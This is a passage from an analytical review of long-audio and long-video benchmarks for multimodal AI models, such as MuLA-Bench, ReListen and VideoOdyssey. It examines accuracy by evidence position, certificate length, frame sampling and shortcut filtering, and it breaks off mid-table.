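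For evidence that starts after two hours, the scores were 49.0% and 15.0%, but this group has only 47 questions across all four tasks. If its mix of tasks matches the full benchmark's, it has nine or ten questions of each of these two kinds. That is too few to show where long-range accuracy starts to fall.

The groups also contain different kinds of question, which could hide a decline in long-range accuracy. Under the rule, a long-range question about speech with evidence in the first ten minutes must also have evidence at least ten minutes later. The first group therefore has no single-fact questions about speech, while the later groups can have many. If combining distant facts is harder than finding one, this lowers the first group's score for a reason unrelated to position, and the line looks flatter than it would if all the groups had the same kinds of question.

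A similar problem could exaggerate the decline in timing. An order question needs at least two events, and its position depends on the earlier one. If two events are placed at random, the earlier one comes a third of the way through the recording on average, while a single event comes halfway through. The early groups therefore probably contain more order questions, which are easier. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, reducing the share of order questions from 60% to 20% would lower timing accuracy by about 15 points even if nothing else changed.

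As in BLAB, the fixed tolerance penalizes later events more if timing errors grow over a recording. They don't have to grow, since *FireRedAudio* (2026) reports that its model's timestamps stay accurate to about a second in recordings of 5 to 50 minutes. The model was trained on long recordings built from accurately timed pieces, with each piece's timestamps shifted to match its position in the full recording.

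MOSS-Audio's input limit has less effect. The model never receives evidence that comes after 54.6 minutes, but it is only one of the eight models and its scores are already low. If its accuracy in the 60–120 minute group were zero instead of its usual level, the eight-model average would fall by about 2 points for long-range questions and 1 point for timing.

The team also fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model of how each factor relates to the odds of a correct answer when the others stay the same. The results are easier to read as changes to a question that models answer correctly 80% of the time:

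| Change to the question | Odds ratio | Accuracy, starting from 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer recording | 0.798 | 76% |
| Evidence relatively later | 0.897 | 78% |
| Evidence relatively more spread out | 0.961 | 79% |
| Timing of speech instead of a spoken fact | 0.147 | 37% |
| Fact about a sound instead of a spoken fact | 0.096 | 28% |

(The first three rows are for an increase of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation among the questions.)

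The type of question matters far more here than the length of the recording or the position of the evidence. The estimate for spread is also compatible with no effect. But the regression assumes that position affects every task equally, although the scores by position suggest that it lowers scores more for timing than for long-range retrieval. The regression also compares different questions about different recordings, so it can't show what would happen if the same evidence were moved. A two-hour podcast may differ from a 25-minute tutorial in many ways besides length.

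### Limited access and limited understanding

Every input fits within Gemini 3.8 Flash's limit, which Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* page gives as about 8.4 hours of audio. The three open models received only the beginning of longer recordings, but the team scored them on every question. The short-clip averages below come from *MOSS-Audio Technical Report* (OpenMOSS Team, 2026) and cover MMAU, MMAU-Pro, MMAR and a speech benchmark called MMSU:

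| Model | Audio received | Short-clip average | MuLA-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MOSS-Audio | first 54.6 minutes | 71.1 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | first 40 minutes | 67.9 | 24.9 |
| Audio Flamingo Next | first 30 minutes | 60.2 | 13.6 |

MOSS-Audio accepted the longest input and had the highest short-clip average, but it scored lowest on MuLA-Bench, missing 86.5% of the questions. The median recording is 36.8 minutes long, and more than half of the recordings fit within the model's limit, so truncation can't be the main reason for its errors.

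Truncation matters more for Audio Flamingo Next, because 92.8% of the recordings last at least 30 minutes. Based on the average length, it received roughly 63% of all the audio. If the evidence were spread evenly and the model missed every question about the part it didn't receive, its 25.8% on spoken facts would correspond to about 41% on questions about the part it did receive. That is still less than half of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 90.3%.

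The team says these scores measure the complete system, including its input limit. That is reasonable for someone choosing a model for hour-long recordings, but it doesn't show how well a model understands the audio it receives. The number of answers doesn't show this either, since Audio Flamingo Next gave a valid response to all but two questions, including those about parts of the recordings it never received. The benchmark lists evidence times for every question, so scoring all the models only on questions whose evidence falls in the first 30 minutes would remove most of the difference in access.

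### Languages and domains

VoiceGiraffe and LongAudioSpan cover only English and Chinese. These are some of the overall scores by language in *MuLA-Bench*:

| Language | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Muse Spark 1.2 | MOSS-Audio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 75.8 | 66.3 | 51.3 | 25.4 |
| Chinese | 72.4 | 65.9 | 22.6 | 25.8 |
| Japanese | 77.5 | 66.6 | 36.6 | 21.6 |
| Korean | 66.4 | 55.3 | 25.8 | 16.8 |
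| Arabic | 71.2 | 59.4 | 31.6 | 3.5 |
| Turkish | 77.4 | 61.8 | 32.6 | 1.7 |

MOSS-Audio did best in English and Chinese and averaged about 12% across the other 14 languages, so a test in only those two would overstate its ability. Its input limit is the same in every language, so truncation is unlikely to explain the gap between 25.4% in English and 1.7% in Turkish. Gemini 3.8 Flash does not have this pattern and scored slightly higher in Turkish and Japanese than in English.

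The team argues that no single ranking of languages by difficulty holds across domains. To measure this, it calculated

R = A(language, domain) − A(language) − A(domain) + A,

where each A is a model's average accuracy on the speech questions in question. R is zero if a language's advantage or disadvantage is the same in every domain. Averaged over the eight models, R for Vietnamese was +14.2 points in entertainment and −13.3 in product reviews, and for Chinese product reviews it was −16.4. Gemini 3.7 Flash's ranking of languages on narrative recordings even had a negative correlation (−0.31) with its overall ranking.

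Much of this could be chance. Each combination of language and domain has only 30 speech questions, and averaging over eight models doesn't help if some of those questions are hard for all of them. If the models' average accuracy varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a plausible guess, R would typically be off by about 5 points. The largest error among 128 combinations would then be about 14 points, close to the extremes the team reports. Unrelated rankings of 16 languages could also easily produce a correlation of −0.31.

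Language rankings would also change a lot between tasks even if every language were equally hard. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Japanese ranks first overall but tenth on timing, while Hindi ranks eighth overall and first on long-range retrieval. However, Japanese leads Turkish by only 0.1 points overall, and with about 63 timing questions per language, each timing score has a margin of error of nearly 12 points.

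## ReListen: answering from one selected minute

In November 2026, Hsu and colleagues compared how a model does on the same question with more or less audio around the answer, which MuLA-Bench's regression couldn't show. They tested one model, Qwen3-Omni, on LongAudioSpan and VoiceGiraffe with four inputs: no audio, the whole recording, one minute that the model had selected, and only the passages that the benchmark marks as evidence.

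A minute is about 2% of an average recording. Given only the selected minute, the model did about as well on LongAudioSpan as it did with the whole recording, and clearly better on VoiceGiraffe. Most questions in these two benchmarks therefore need very little of the hour, though some need much more.

### How the model selects a minute

The method, ReListen, needs no extra training. Software cuts the recording into 20-second windows that start every 10 seconds, which makes about 295 windows for an average LongAudioSpan recording. The model receives each window separately, along with the question and its options, and has to say whether the excerpt contains information that helps answer the question. It doesn't write a reply. The software reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word and calculates the log-odds score

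ℓᵢ = log P(yes | window i, question) − log P(no | window i, question).

A score above zero means that "yes" is more likely. The software takes the highest-scoring window, then the next highest that doesn't overlap it, and stops at three. Here is an invented ranking:

| Window | P(yes) | P(no) | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41:10–41:30 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 | taken |
| 41:20–41:40 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.73 | skipped, overlaps the first |
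| 12:00–12:20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 | taken |
| 55:30–55:50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.85 | taken |
| 03:40–04:00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −1.39 | not needed |

The rule always selects three windows, so the one at 55:30 is included even though the model rated it unhelpful. The model then receives the three excerpts in chronological order, each labeled with its start and end time, and answers the question.

One question about an 84-minute recording asks how many people speak during a debate about pineapple pizza and cold pizza. The model answered correctly when given its selected minute. It wrongly answered "4" when given the whole recording, when given three evenly spaced windows, and when given no audio.

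ReListen answers from a single minute after scanning the whole recording, almost every second of it twice. On one graphics processor, this took about 17 seconds per question, compared with 11 or 12 when the model was given the whole recording at once. But with ReListen the model never has to process more than a minute of sound at a time, whereas whole recordings longer than about 62 minutes didn't fit on one processor.

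### Accuracy with more and less audio

Hsu and colleagues chose the settings on half of LongAudioSpan's recordings. They then tested the method on the 540 natural questions about the other half and on 1,499 VoiceGiraffe questions. The table gives accuracy in percent, with and without the questions whose options are times:

| What the model receives | LongAudioSpan, all | LongAudioSpan, no times | VoiceGiraffe, all | VoiceGiraffe, no times |
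| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No audio | 43.5 | 45.3 | 34.5 | 34.6 |
| Three evenly spaced windows | 45.0 | 49.0 | 40.7 | 41.6 |
| Whole recording with written times | 54.6 | 59.9 | 51.4 | 52.1 |
| Selected minute | 53.5 | 57.3 | 62.0 | 58.8 |
| Marked evidence, up to two minutes | 72.7 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 69.7 |

(The last row covers only the 487 LongAudioSpan questions with marked evidence. Most of the final column comes from subtracting VoiceGiraffe's temporal localization questions from the totals.)

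Timing questions need to be considered separately because the time labels on the excerpts can give away the answer. For one VoiceGiraffe question about when the speakers compare phone apps with slot machines, the correct option is 1338 to 1366 seconds. The marked evidence is labeled with the same start and end times, so the model only has to match the numbers. It answered 98.4% of timing questions correctly from the marked evidence, 78.0% from the selected minute, and 48.0% from the whole recording. Excluding these questions reduces the selected minute's lead on VoiceGiraffe from 10.6 points to 6.7.

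On questions without times, hearing the whole recording improved the model's results over no audio by only about half as much as hearing the evidence alone, even though the whole recording almost always contains the evidence. The model, the question and the relevant passages are the same in both conditions, so the rest of the recording causes the gap, either because the model can't find the passage or because other material distracts it. Distance between pieces of evidence can't explain much of the gap, since the evidence is close together for most questions.

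The design of the questions contributes to this result. Two-thirds of the questions in *VoiceGiraffe* are single-hop, so a short excerpt should be enough to answer them. Many questions also describe the scene at length before asking about it, which gives the scan plenty to match. One mentions coaches telling a fighter to breathe and "catch some air" between rounds, then asks which sound is audible in the background. Someone asking about a meeting they missed might not be able to describe it in such detail.

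### Missing the evidence and failing to use it

The selected minute overlapped the marked evidence for 69.2% of the LongAudioSpan questions and 88.5% of the VoiceGiraffe questions. The overlap rates were 18.7% and 11.1% for three evenly spaced windows, and 45.2% and 58.8% for searching a transcript for words from the question and its options.

These hit rates are generous, because an overlap of a single second counts. They do allow a rough separation of two kinds of failure on LongAudioSpan. When the minute missed the evidence, the model answered 38.7% of the questions correctly, the same as without audio. The other figures below follow from the reported totals:

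| | Share of questions | Selected minute | Marked evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minute overlaps the evidence | 69% | about 59% | about 74% |
| Minute misses the evidence | 31% | 39% | about 71% |

The model's accuracy was 20 points lower with its selected minute than with the marked evidence. About 10 of those points come from questions where the scan missed the evidence, and the other 10 from questions where it found at least part of it. Better search would therefore fix only about a fifth of the roughly 47% of questions that the model got wrong from its selected minute. The model still got 27% of the questions wrong when it received the marked evidence and little else. Those errors could come from mishearing, poor reasoning, incomplete evidence markings or mistakes in the answer key.

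Search failures matter even less on VoiceGiraffe, where answering from the selected minute scores 12.5 points lower than answering from the marked evidence. If a miss lowers the score by about 32 points, as it does on LongAudioSpan, misses account for less than 4 of those 12.5 points.

The selected minute can count as a hit even if it contains only part of the evidence. On VoiceGiraffe's causal questions, the minute overlapped the evidence 93.6% of the time, but accuracy was 47.2%, compared with 69.2% when the model answered from the marked evidence. Evidence for these questions probably lasts almost three minutes on average, so one minute often covers only part of the sequence.

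To test whether missing parts explain the errors on hits, Hsu and colleagues gave the model more audio from the same ranking. They looked at 484 LongAudioSpan questions, from both halves, that had no time options and for which the minute overlapped the evidence:

| Audio received | Share of the evidence included | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 38% | 64.3% |
| 3 minutes | 55% | 63.0% |
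| 10 minutes | 74% | 64.7% |
| Marked evidence only | – | 72.9% |

Nearly doubling the amount of evidence made no difference when irrelevant audio came with it. The researchers conclude that the remaining problem is how the model uses what it hears. The result could also mean that the extra evidence helped, but the irrelevant audio distracted the model enough to cancel the gain. Adding irrelevant audio to the marked evidence, a minute at a time, would show how much it distracts the model.

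More audio did help on the 203 questions where the selected minute had missed the evidence, raising accuracy from 45.3% with one minute to 59.1% with ten. The largest gain seems to come from hearing any of the evidence. This matches the results on EgoSchema, where choosing an answer took much less video than confirming it.

### Listening to an excerpt or reading it

The model also transcribed the excerpts and answered from its own transcripts instead of the sound. The scores cover LongAudioSpan questions without time options and all of VoiceGiraffe:

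| Questions | Excerpts | Listening | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongAudioSpan | selected minute | 60.5 | 59.4 |
| LongAudioSpan | marked evidence | 70.9 | 70.1 |
| VoiceGiraffe, content | selected minute | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| VoiceGiraffe, content | marked evidence | 78.3 | 76.3 |
| VoiceGiraffe, sounds and voices | selected minute | 58.7 | 50.1 |
| VoiceGiraffe, sounds and voices | marked evidence | 67.9 | 48.4 |

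(On LongAudioSpan, the model received slices of an encoding of the whole recording, which is why 60.5 differs from the 57.3 above.)

A transcript works as well as the audio for questions about content, but much worse for questions about sounds and voices. Much of that loss comes from writing down only the words. When the model also noted voices and other sounds in the selected minute, it scored 57.7% on the sound and voice questions, about the same as from listening. With the marked evidence, it scored 58.2% from notes and 67.9% from listening.

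Qwen3-Omni transcribed each LongAudioSpan recording in 30-second pieces and then answered from the full transcript. On questions without time options, it scored about 67% this way, compared with 59.9% when it received the audio of the whole recording at once. Because the model made the transcripts itself, this is good evidence that long audio input is a problem for it, separate from its ability to recognize speech or reason over a long text.

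### When the evidence covers half the recording

In the test half of LongAudioSpan, the evidence spans at least half the recording for 61 of the 540 questions. The full recording wins easily here:

| What the model receives | Correct, out of 61 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No audio | 30 | 49.2% |
| Selected minute | 34 | 55.7% |
| Ten selected minutes | 44 | 72.1% |
| Whole recording | 45 | 73.8% |

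The other half of the benchmark has 72 such questions and shows the same pattern, with scores of 62.5% for the selected minute and 77.8% for the whole recording. On the remaining 479 test questions, the two scores are about equal, at 53.2% and 52.2%.

Ten selected minutes nearly closed the gap, so even these questions rarely need every part of the recording. Their evidence span is long, covering more than half the running time, but their temporal certificate is fairly short, with a median of 170 seconds of marked evidence. The gap was larger on recordings of 30 to 60 minutes, where ten selected minutes scored 61.5% and the whole recording 71.8%, but with only 39 questions that difference is four answers.

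On VoiceGiraffe's 31 questions of this kind, answering from the selected minute was more accurate, at 54.8% against 35.5%. That is 17 correct answers against 11, too few to show that wide-span questions on VoiceGiraffe need less audio.

### Counting and repeated events

Selecting the most relevant minute is a poor strategy for counting, because one missed event makes the total wrong. On LongAudioSpan's 52 counting questions, the model scored 36.5% with the selected minute, 46.2% with ten minutes and 51.9% with the whole recording. But it scored 48.1% with no audio, only two questions fewer than with the whole recording. Counting requires a wider search, but this model seems to count badly even when it doesn't have to search, since it scored only 55.3% when given the marked evidence.

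LongAudioSpan's chains have a related problem. If a question asks about the second burst of birdsong, every burst matches the description equally well. For these questions, Hsu and colleagues added small sound detectors and a formula for choosing the right occurrence. If candidate j has probability pⱼ of being a real event, its probability of being the k-th one is

πⱼ = pⱼ × P(exactly k − 1 of the earlier candidates are real).

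Suppose that two faint sounds each have a probability of 0.45 and a later, clear one has 0.90. A rule that keeps only candidates above 0.5 finds one event, so it cannot identify a second occurrence. The formula gives the clear sound a probability of 0.90 × (2 × 0.45 × 0.55), or about 0.45, of being the second event. The second faint sound gets 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20, so the system picks the clear one.

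This version reached a chain score of 60.7%, compared with 17.2% for answering from the whole recording. The 60.7% isn't comparable with the scores of general models, because the team trained the detectors on edits made with the benchmark's own software and tuned the probabilities on half of the benchmark's recordings. Without the detectors, the score was 35.9%. In a more natural test, on coughs in real meetings, the scan alone located the requested cough to within 30 seconds for 37.0% of questions, compared with 3.8% for a randomly chosen time. It counted the coughs correctly in only about a quarter of the meetings.

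The chains also include a clearer case of long-range dependency. When the model received a minute of audio around the correct occurrence, it correctly answered 88.9% of the questions about what people were saying there, but only 56.1% of those about how that passage relates to the rest of the recording, which the minute doesn't include.

Counting remains harder than detection in systems that index a recording in advance. In *Event-Grounded Question Answering over Long Audio via Structured Retrieval*, Hegde, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) built two artificial 24-hour recordings, one of a home and one of a factory, and stored every detected sound and its time in a database. Their system correctly said whether a sound had occurred in 94% and 92% of cases, but gave the exact count in only 75% and 53%.

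### Finding a passage in LAT-Bench

LAT-Bench, by Shao and colleagues, tests search more directly because the answer is a time interval. It contains 40 hours of Chinese and English audio, in recordings of up to 30 minutes. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted timed descriptions of five-minute chunks, and three people then reviewed each question. The reviewers' intervals agreed closely, with an average intersection over union (IoU) of 89.7%.

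Hsu and colleagues used the same scan on 1,002 of its questions. For each one, the system starts from the highest-scoring window and extends it in both directions for as long as the scores stay above zero. These are the results in percent:

| System | Mean IoU | Answers with IoU of at least 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Omni, whole recording | 12.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni, whole recording with written times | 39.3 | 15.7 |
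| LAT-Audio, trained for this task | 46.3 | 32.5 |
| ReListen | 47.7 | 19.2 |

Giving the model written times more than tripled its score with the recording unchanged, which agrees with the results of Kutsakov and colleagues. The scan found the right area about as well as LAT-Audio but was less precise about the boundaries, partly because its windows start only every 10 seconds. For example, one passage runs from 1:09 to 1:26. If the scan returned the two windows that together cover 1:00 to 1:30, its answer would contain the whole passage but have an IoU of only 17/30, or 57%.

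### Other models and HARP

The main ReListen results all come from Qwen3-Omni, mostly on English and Mandarin speech. A smaller model from the same family, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, also benefited, scoring 51.9% on LongAudioSpan from its selected minute, compared with 43.7% from evenly spaced windows. But stronger models may lose much less accuracy when given an hour of audio. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 76.0% on VoiceGiraffe from whole recordings, slightly more than Qwen3-Omni scored from the marked evidence alone.

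*HARP* (Li, Someki and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence on search, though it also used Qwen3-Omni. The system divides a recording into segments and stores transcripts, labels and numerical representations of the sound. The model then plans a search by keyword, similarity or both, and answers from the retrieved text, audio clips or both. The questions cover emotions in podcasts, symptoms in simulated medical consultations, and the quality of songs in 75-minute medleys.

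With both kinds of search and both kinds of evidence, the model answered 61.6% of the questions correctly. When it received the correct segments instead, accuracy rose to 73.7%. The 12-point gain is about the same as on VoiceGiraffe, and again about a quarter of the answers were still wrong. The gain was largest for finding a moment when a particular speaker showed a given emotion, where accuracy rose from 32.1% to 83.3%. Correct segments made no real difference for symptoms that a patient mentions. Li and colleagues did not test the model on whole recordings, because the audio exceeded its context window, so their results can't show whether search beats listening to everything.

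They also checked whether the model's explanations matched the recording and the retrieved evidence. Only 43.7% passed, compared with 49.6% when the model was given the correct segments. Among runs where the system had to find the segments itself, the gap between answers and explanations was widest when it searched by similarity alone for songs specified by their time or position in the medley. It chose the better of two songs 48.7% of the time, about what guessing would produce, and none of its explanations were valid. Multiple-choice accuracy in ReListen's tests could hide the same problem, because a model can choose the right option after hearing the wrong minute.

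## VideoOdyssey: questions that require continuous watching

A single selected minute was enough to answer most questions in LongAudioSpan and VoiceGiraffe. In *VideoOdyssey*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different team from AudioMarathon's, tried to write questions that need much more. The benchmark, released in May 2026, uses 100 YouTube videos, including films, tennis matches and surveillance footage. Every video lasts more than an hour, and the average is 109 minutes. The visual set has 1,618 questions about the pictures, and the audio-visual set has 1,062 that require both pictures and sound. Every question has four answer options.

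People do far better than models on both sets. But on the visual set the leading models received only 128 still frames per video, about one every 51 seconds, so many of their errors may concern details missing from those frames.

### What a continuous certificate measures

VideoOdyssey explains its measure, the continuous certificate, with a question about surveillance footage: "How many times did the man appear in this video?" The continuous certificate is the length of unbroken recording a person must watch to answer the question. Suppose the man walks past for 20 seconds at minutes 10, 30 and 70 of a 100-minute recording. Those three excerpts total one minute, but they don't rule out a fourth appearance. Someone has to watch the rest to confirm that he is absent, so the continuous certificate is 100 minutes.

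VideoOdyssey contrasts the continuous certificate with EgoSchema's temporal certificate, which adds up the lengths of separate excerpts. The two measures agree for this question, because a temporal certificate would also have to include all 100 minutes. They differ when the evidence lies at a few separate points and the recording between them doesn't matter. The meeting question about two budget figures has a continuous certificate of 52 minutes, even though 20 seconds of excerpts could be enough to answer it.

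When the evidence was in several places, annotators followed instructions to mark the whole interval from the start of the first piece to the end of the last, called the evidence span. A long continuous certificate can therefore mean that a person has to watch all of it, or only that two short moments are far apart.

The marked interval may sometimes differ from what a person has to check. One question asks when a flamingo first and last appears, and every option starts at about 2 minutes and ends at about 2 hours and 16 minutes. Under the rule, the interval would cover the 134 minutes between the two appearances. But to verify the answer, a person can skip those minutes and needs to check that no flamingo appears before the first time or after the last.

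### Long videos with short certificates

LVBench, an earlier benchmark, has 1,549 questions about 103 YouTube videos that average 68 minutes. The questions cover six abilities, from recognizing people and objects to summarizing, according to *Caption-once, Frames-on-Demand* (2026), which tests a video system on LVBench. *LVOmniBench* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has 1,014 questions that combine pictures and sound, about videos that average 34.5 minutes.

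He and colleagues estimated the continuous certificates of these and 15 other benchmarks, including Video-MME, a widely used test with videos of very different lengths:

| Benchmark | Average video | Average continuous certificate | Certificate as a share of the video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LVBench | 68 minutes | 4.1 minutes | 6% |
| LVOmniBench | 34.5 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 2% |
| Video-MME | 17 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 35% |
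| VideoOdyssey, visual | 109 minutes | 16.0 minutes | 15% |
| VideoOdyssey, audio-visual | 109 minutes | 12.8 minutes | 12% |

LVBench's videos are four times as long as Video-MME's, but its average certificate is shorter. The claim that VideoOdyssey's visual set quadruples the certificate uses LVBench as the baseline. The visual set's certificate is 2.7 times as long as Video-MME's.

The team sampled 100 questions from each of the other benchmarks, covering all the question types. The sampled LVOmniBench questions required an average of 0.8 minutes of video, so at most two of the 100 can have required a whole video of average length. For LVBench, the maximum is six.

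These averages are rough. A few long certificates can move the average a lot, and if certificate lengths in a benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 2 minutes. The team also reports spending just over four hours on each benchmark. If that is the total, it allows about two and a half minutes per question, which is less than it takes to watch LVBench's average certificate once. LVBench labels the shortest relevant segment for nearly every question, so averaging those labels would have avoided the sampling error. *WorldMM* (2025) used them to sort 1,534 questions into groups that need less than 30 seconds, 30 seconds to 5 minutes, or more than 5 minutes.

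The measure also depends on annotators' judgment about which evidence is necessary, how much of a scene makes it recognizable, and whether a man's absence counts as evidence. To check the labels, He and colleagues had all the VideoOdyssey questions independently annotated again. The first and second intervals fell in the same length range for about 98% of questions, and their median overlap was 100%, so at least half of the pairs matched exactly or almost exactly. This close agreement shows that trained people can apply the rule consistently, but the estimates for other benchmarks were not checked this way.

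VideoOdyssey's average certificate length is misleading in a different way, because a minority of the questions account for most of it. On the visual set, 57% of the questions have a certificate of less than three minutes, while the quarter with certificates of 15 minutes or more account for at least 78% of the total certificate time. A typical question is therefore about a short passage in a very long video, as in the benchmarks that VideoOdyssey criticizes, although VideoOdyssey has many more questions that require watching longer stretches.

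### Handwritten questions and a lenient filter

Fourteen annotators wrote the questions and marked the certificates. They could move freely through the video and replay parts of it, and were told to write as many questions as possible that require following a long stretch of the video. Unlike most questions in LongAudioSpan and VoiceGiraffe, these don't depend on a model's captions.

A reviewer then watched the marked interval for each question and checked that it gave one clear answer. Reviewers corrected about 2% of the answers to visual-set questions with the longest certificates, and human test-takers got 25% of these questions wrong. Checking an answer is easier than working it out, especially with replays, but these questions are hard enough that some wrong counts probably remain.

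The team also used models to look for shortcuts. For the visual set, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 tried to answer from the text alone. For the audio-visual set, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni tried with only the pictures or only the sound. These checks and the human review removed 46 of 1,664 visual questions and 79 of 1,141 audio-visual ones.

Those numbers are too small for a strict filter. A model that guesses at random gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so discarding every question that one model answered correctly would have removed more than 400 from the visual set. Discarding only the questions that both models answered correctly would still have removed about 100 by chance. The team must have used a more lenient rule, and many questions that a model can answer from the text probably remain in the set.

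*Video-Index*, a later audit, supports this. It reports that adding video to the text lowered accuracy on VideoOdyssey by more than 9 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 35% with 32 frames, so the score without video was probably about 44% or higher. The two scores may come from different models, which would explain some of the gap, but 44% is well above the 25% expected from guessing.

On the audio-visual set, people scored 32.4% without sound and 33.3% without pictures, so they do seem to need both to answer the questions. But Gemini 3 Flash did best with pictures alone, scoring above the 44.3% it got with both and beating people in the same condition by at least 12 points. It must have used clues that people missed or ignored, perhaps in the wording of the options.

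LVOmniBench had a similar problem, even though Tao and colleagues used a stricter filter that cut its questions from over 1,500 to 1,014. Gemini 3 Flash still scored 46.2% without sound, compared with 59.0% with it. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 65.8%.

### Scores by certificate level

People scored 84.4% on VideoOdyssey's visual set and 80.7% on the audio-visual set. The best model on both was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 56.3% and 46.1%.

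He and colleagues divided the questions into five levels by the length of the certificate, and they report that most models get worse as it grows. They give exact scores by level for four models on whole videos, two on each set:

| Certificate | Visual questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B | Audio-visual questions | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-Omni |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| under 30 seconds | 539 | 47.1 | 41.0 | 244 | 44.7 | 27.1 |
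| 30 seconds to 3 minutes | 382 | 49.5 | 42.7 | 341 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| 3–15 minutes | 288 | 53.8 | 43.1 | 272 | 47.1 | 28.3 |
| 15–60 minutes | 272 | 54.4 | 39.0 | 133 | 44.4 | 29.3 |
| an hour or more | 137 | 50.4 | 31.4 | 72 | 45.8 | 38.9 |

Only Qwen3-VL-235B fits the description. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on the shortest certificates, and Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well at every length. Qwen3-Omni did best on the longest, though with 72 questions the margin of error is about 11 points.

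People show a clearer decline. Their accuracy on the visual set fell from 90.7% at the shortest level to 74.5% at the longest. On the audio-visual set it fell from about 83% to 71.1%. But the levels also contain different tasks, and the scores on the visual set suggest that the task matters more than the certificate:

| Task | Average certificate | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
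| Putting events in order | 32.3 minutes | 90.8 | 70.8 |
| Counting | 31.4 minutes | 74.3 | 34.2 |
| Giving the time of an event | 17.1 minutes | 96.4 | 49.2 |
| Explaining a cause | 4.4 minutes | 86.9 | 59.4 |
| Describing a scene | 1.3 minutes | 93.9 | 59.2 |

Ordering and counting have almost the same average certificate, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored twice as high on ordering. It also did better at ordering than at describing a single scene, which takes about a minute of video. People scored lowest on counting of all the visual tasks, so their decline at the longest level may come partly from a larger share of counting questions there. On the audio-visual set, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 34.0% on ordering, but that score is based on 50 questions and half as many frames.

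According to the paper's appendix, which is more careful than the main text, a longer certificate doesn't by itself lower accuracy, since the type of reasoning and the wrong options also affect difficulty.

### One frame every 51 seconds

People watched the videos, while the leading models received 128 frames on the visual set and 64 on the audio-visual set. If a video lasts T seconds and a model receives N evenly spaced frames, the chance that at least one of them falls in a passage of L seconds is

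N × L / T,

up to a maximum of 1. For a 109-minute video and 128 frames, the chance is 20% for a 10-second passage and 59% for a 30-second one. If the certificates in the shortest level are spread evenly between 0 and 30 seconds, the models received no frame from the relevant passage for about 71% of those questions. This level makes up a third of the visual set.

Counting questions are even harder to answer from sparse frames. One asks how many oat-milk lattes a café sells in the first hour of a video. If there were four sales, each visible for 10 seconds, sampling one frame every 51 seconds would have about a 0.2% chance of catching all four. The flamingo question has a similar problem, because its options for the first appearance run from 2:21 to 2:24 in one-second steps, and frames 51 seconds apart can't distinguish them.

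The team used still frames because most of the models couldn't take in a whole video and some videos wouldn't have fit. This makes the comparison between models fairer but the comparison with people much less fair. It also means a low score doesn't show poor memory or reasoning.

In another experiment, models received only the certificate interval instead of the whole video. In the first version they also received more frames from it, at one per second for intervals shorter than about two minutes. Accuracy on the shortest level rose by 20 points or more, and He and colleagues took this as confirmation that models have trouble searching long videos. They later added a version that kept the original frame spacing, which leaves about one frame for a passage of under 30 seconds. These are the scores on the shortest level:

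| Model | Whole video | Interval only, original spacing | Interval only, more frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, visual | 47.1 | 50.1 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, visual | 41.0 | 41.9 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, audio-visual | 44.7 | 67.6 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni, audio-visual | 27.1 | 46.7 | 61.1 |

On the visual set, replacing the whole video with one frame from the right passage added only 1 to 3 points, while more frames from that passage added 18 or 19. The main problem was therefore too few frames, and better search through the original 128 would not have helped much.

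The audio-visual set gives the opposite result. Gemini 3 Flash gained 23 points when given only the relevant interval with frames at the original spacing, and almost nothing more from extra frames. The sound in the interval was probably continuous, so the model could use all of it once it no longer had to find the right few seconds in nearly two hours of audio. This agrees with the ReListen results. For Qwen3-Omni, some of the gain may come from receiving audio that was previously beyond its input limit.

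For certificates of 15 to 60 minutes, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.4% with the whole video and 54.0% with the interval at the original spacing. Its score fell to 38.6% with more frames from the same interval, and this drop remains unexplained. The team suggests that so much dense material overloads the model. But the model also received the whole video as 128 frames, and Qwen3-VL-235B improved from 39.0% to 48.5% with the same change. A problem with that Gemini run seems at least as likely.

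The team also tested Deep Video Discovery, a system that looks for relevant clips and inspects them before answering. On 150 questions, it raised GPT-5.2's score from 50.7% to 52.7%. The paper reports that the system helps on questions with short certificates and hurts on those with longer ones. With GPT-5.2, it lost three answers across two levels and gained one at the longest level. The results with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini are better evidence of harm, because the system lost nine of the 65 questions with certificates over three minutes.

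### Newer models with more frames

When He and colleagues doubled the number of frames, from 64 to 128 or from 32 to 64, the scores of four models changed by less than 3 points in either direction. This doesn't show that frames are unimportant, because even 128 frames miss most short events. *Video-Index* tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5, with up to 600 frames, on samples of 300 or 320 questions per benchmark:

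| Benchmark | Chance | 32 frames | 128 frames | 512 frames | 600 frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VideoOdyssey | 25 | 49 | 54 | 61 | 58 |
| LVBench | 25 | 57 | 64 | 74 | 75 |
| HourVideo | 20 | 25 | 26 | 26 | 23 |

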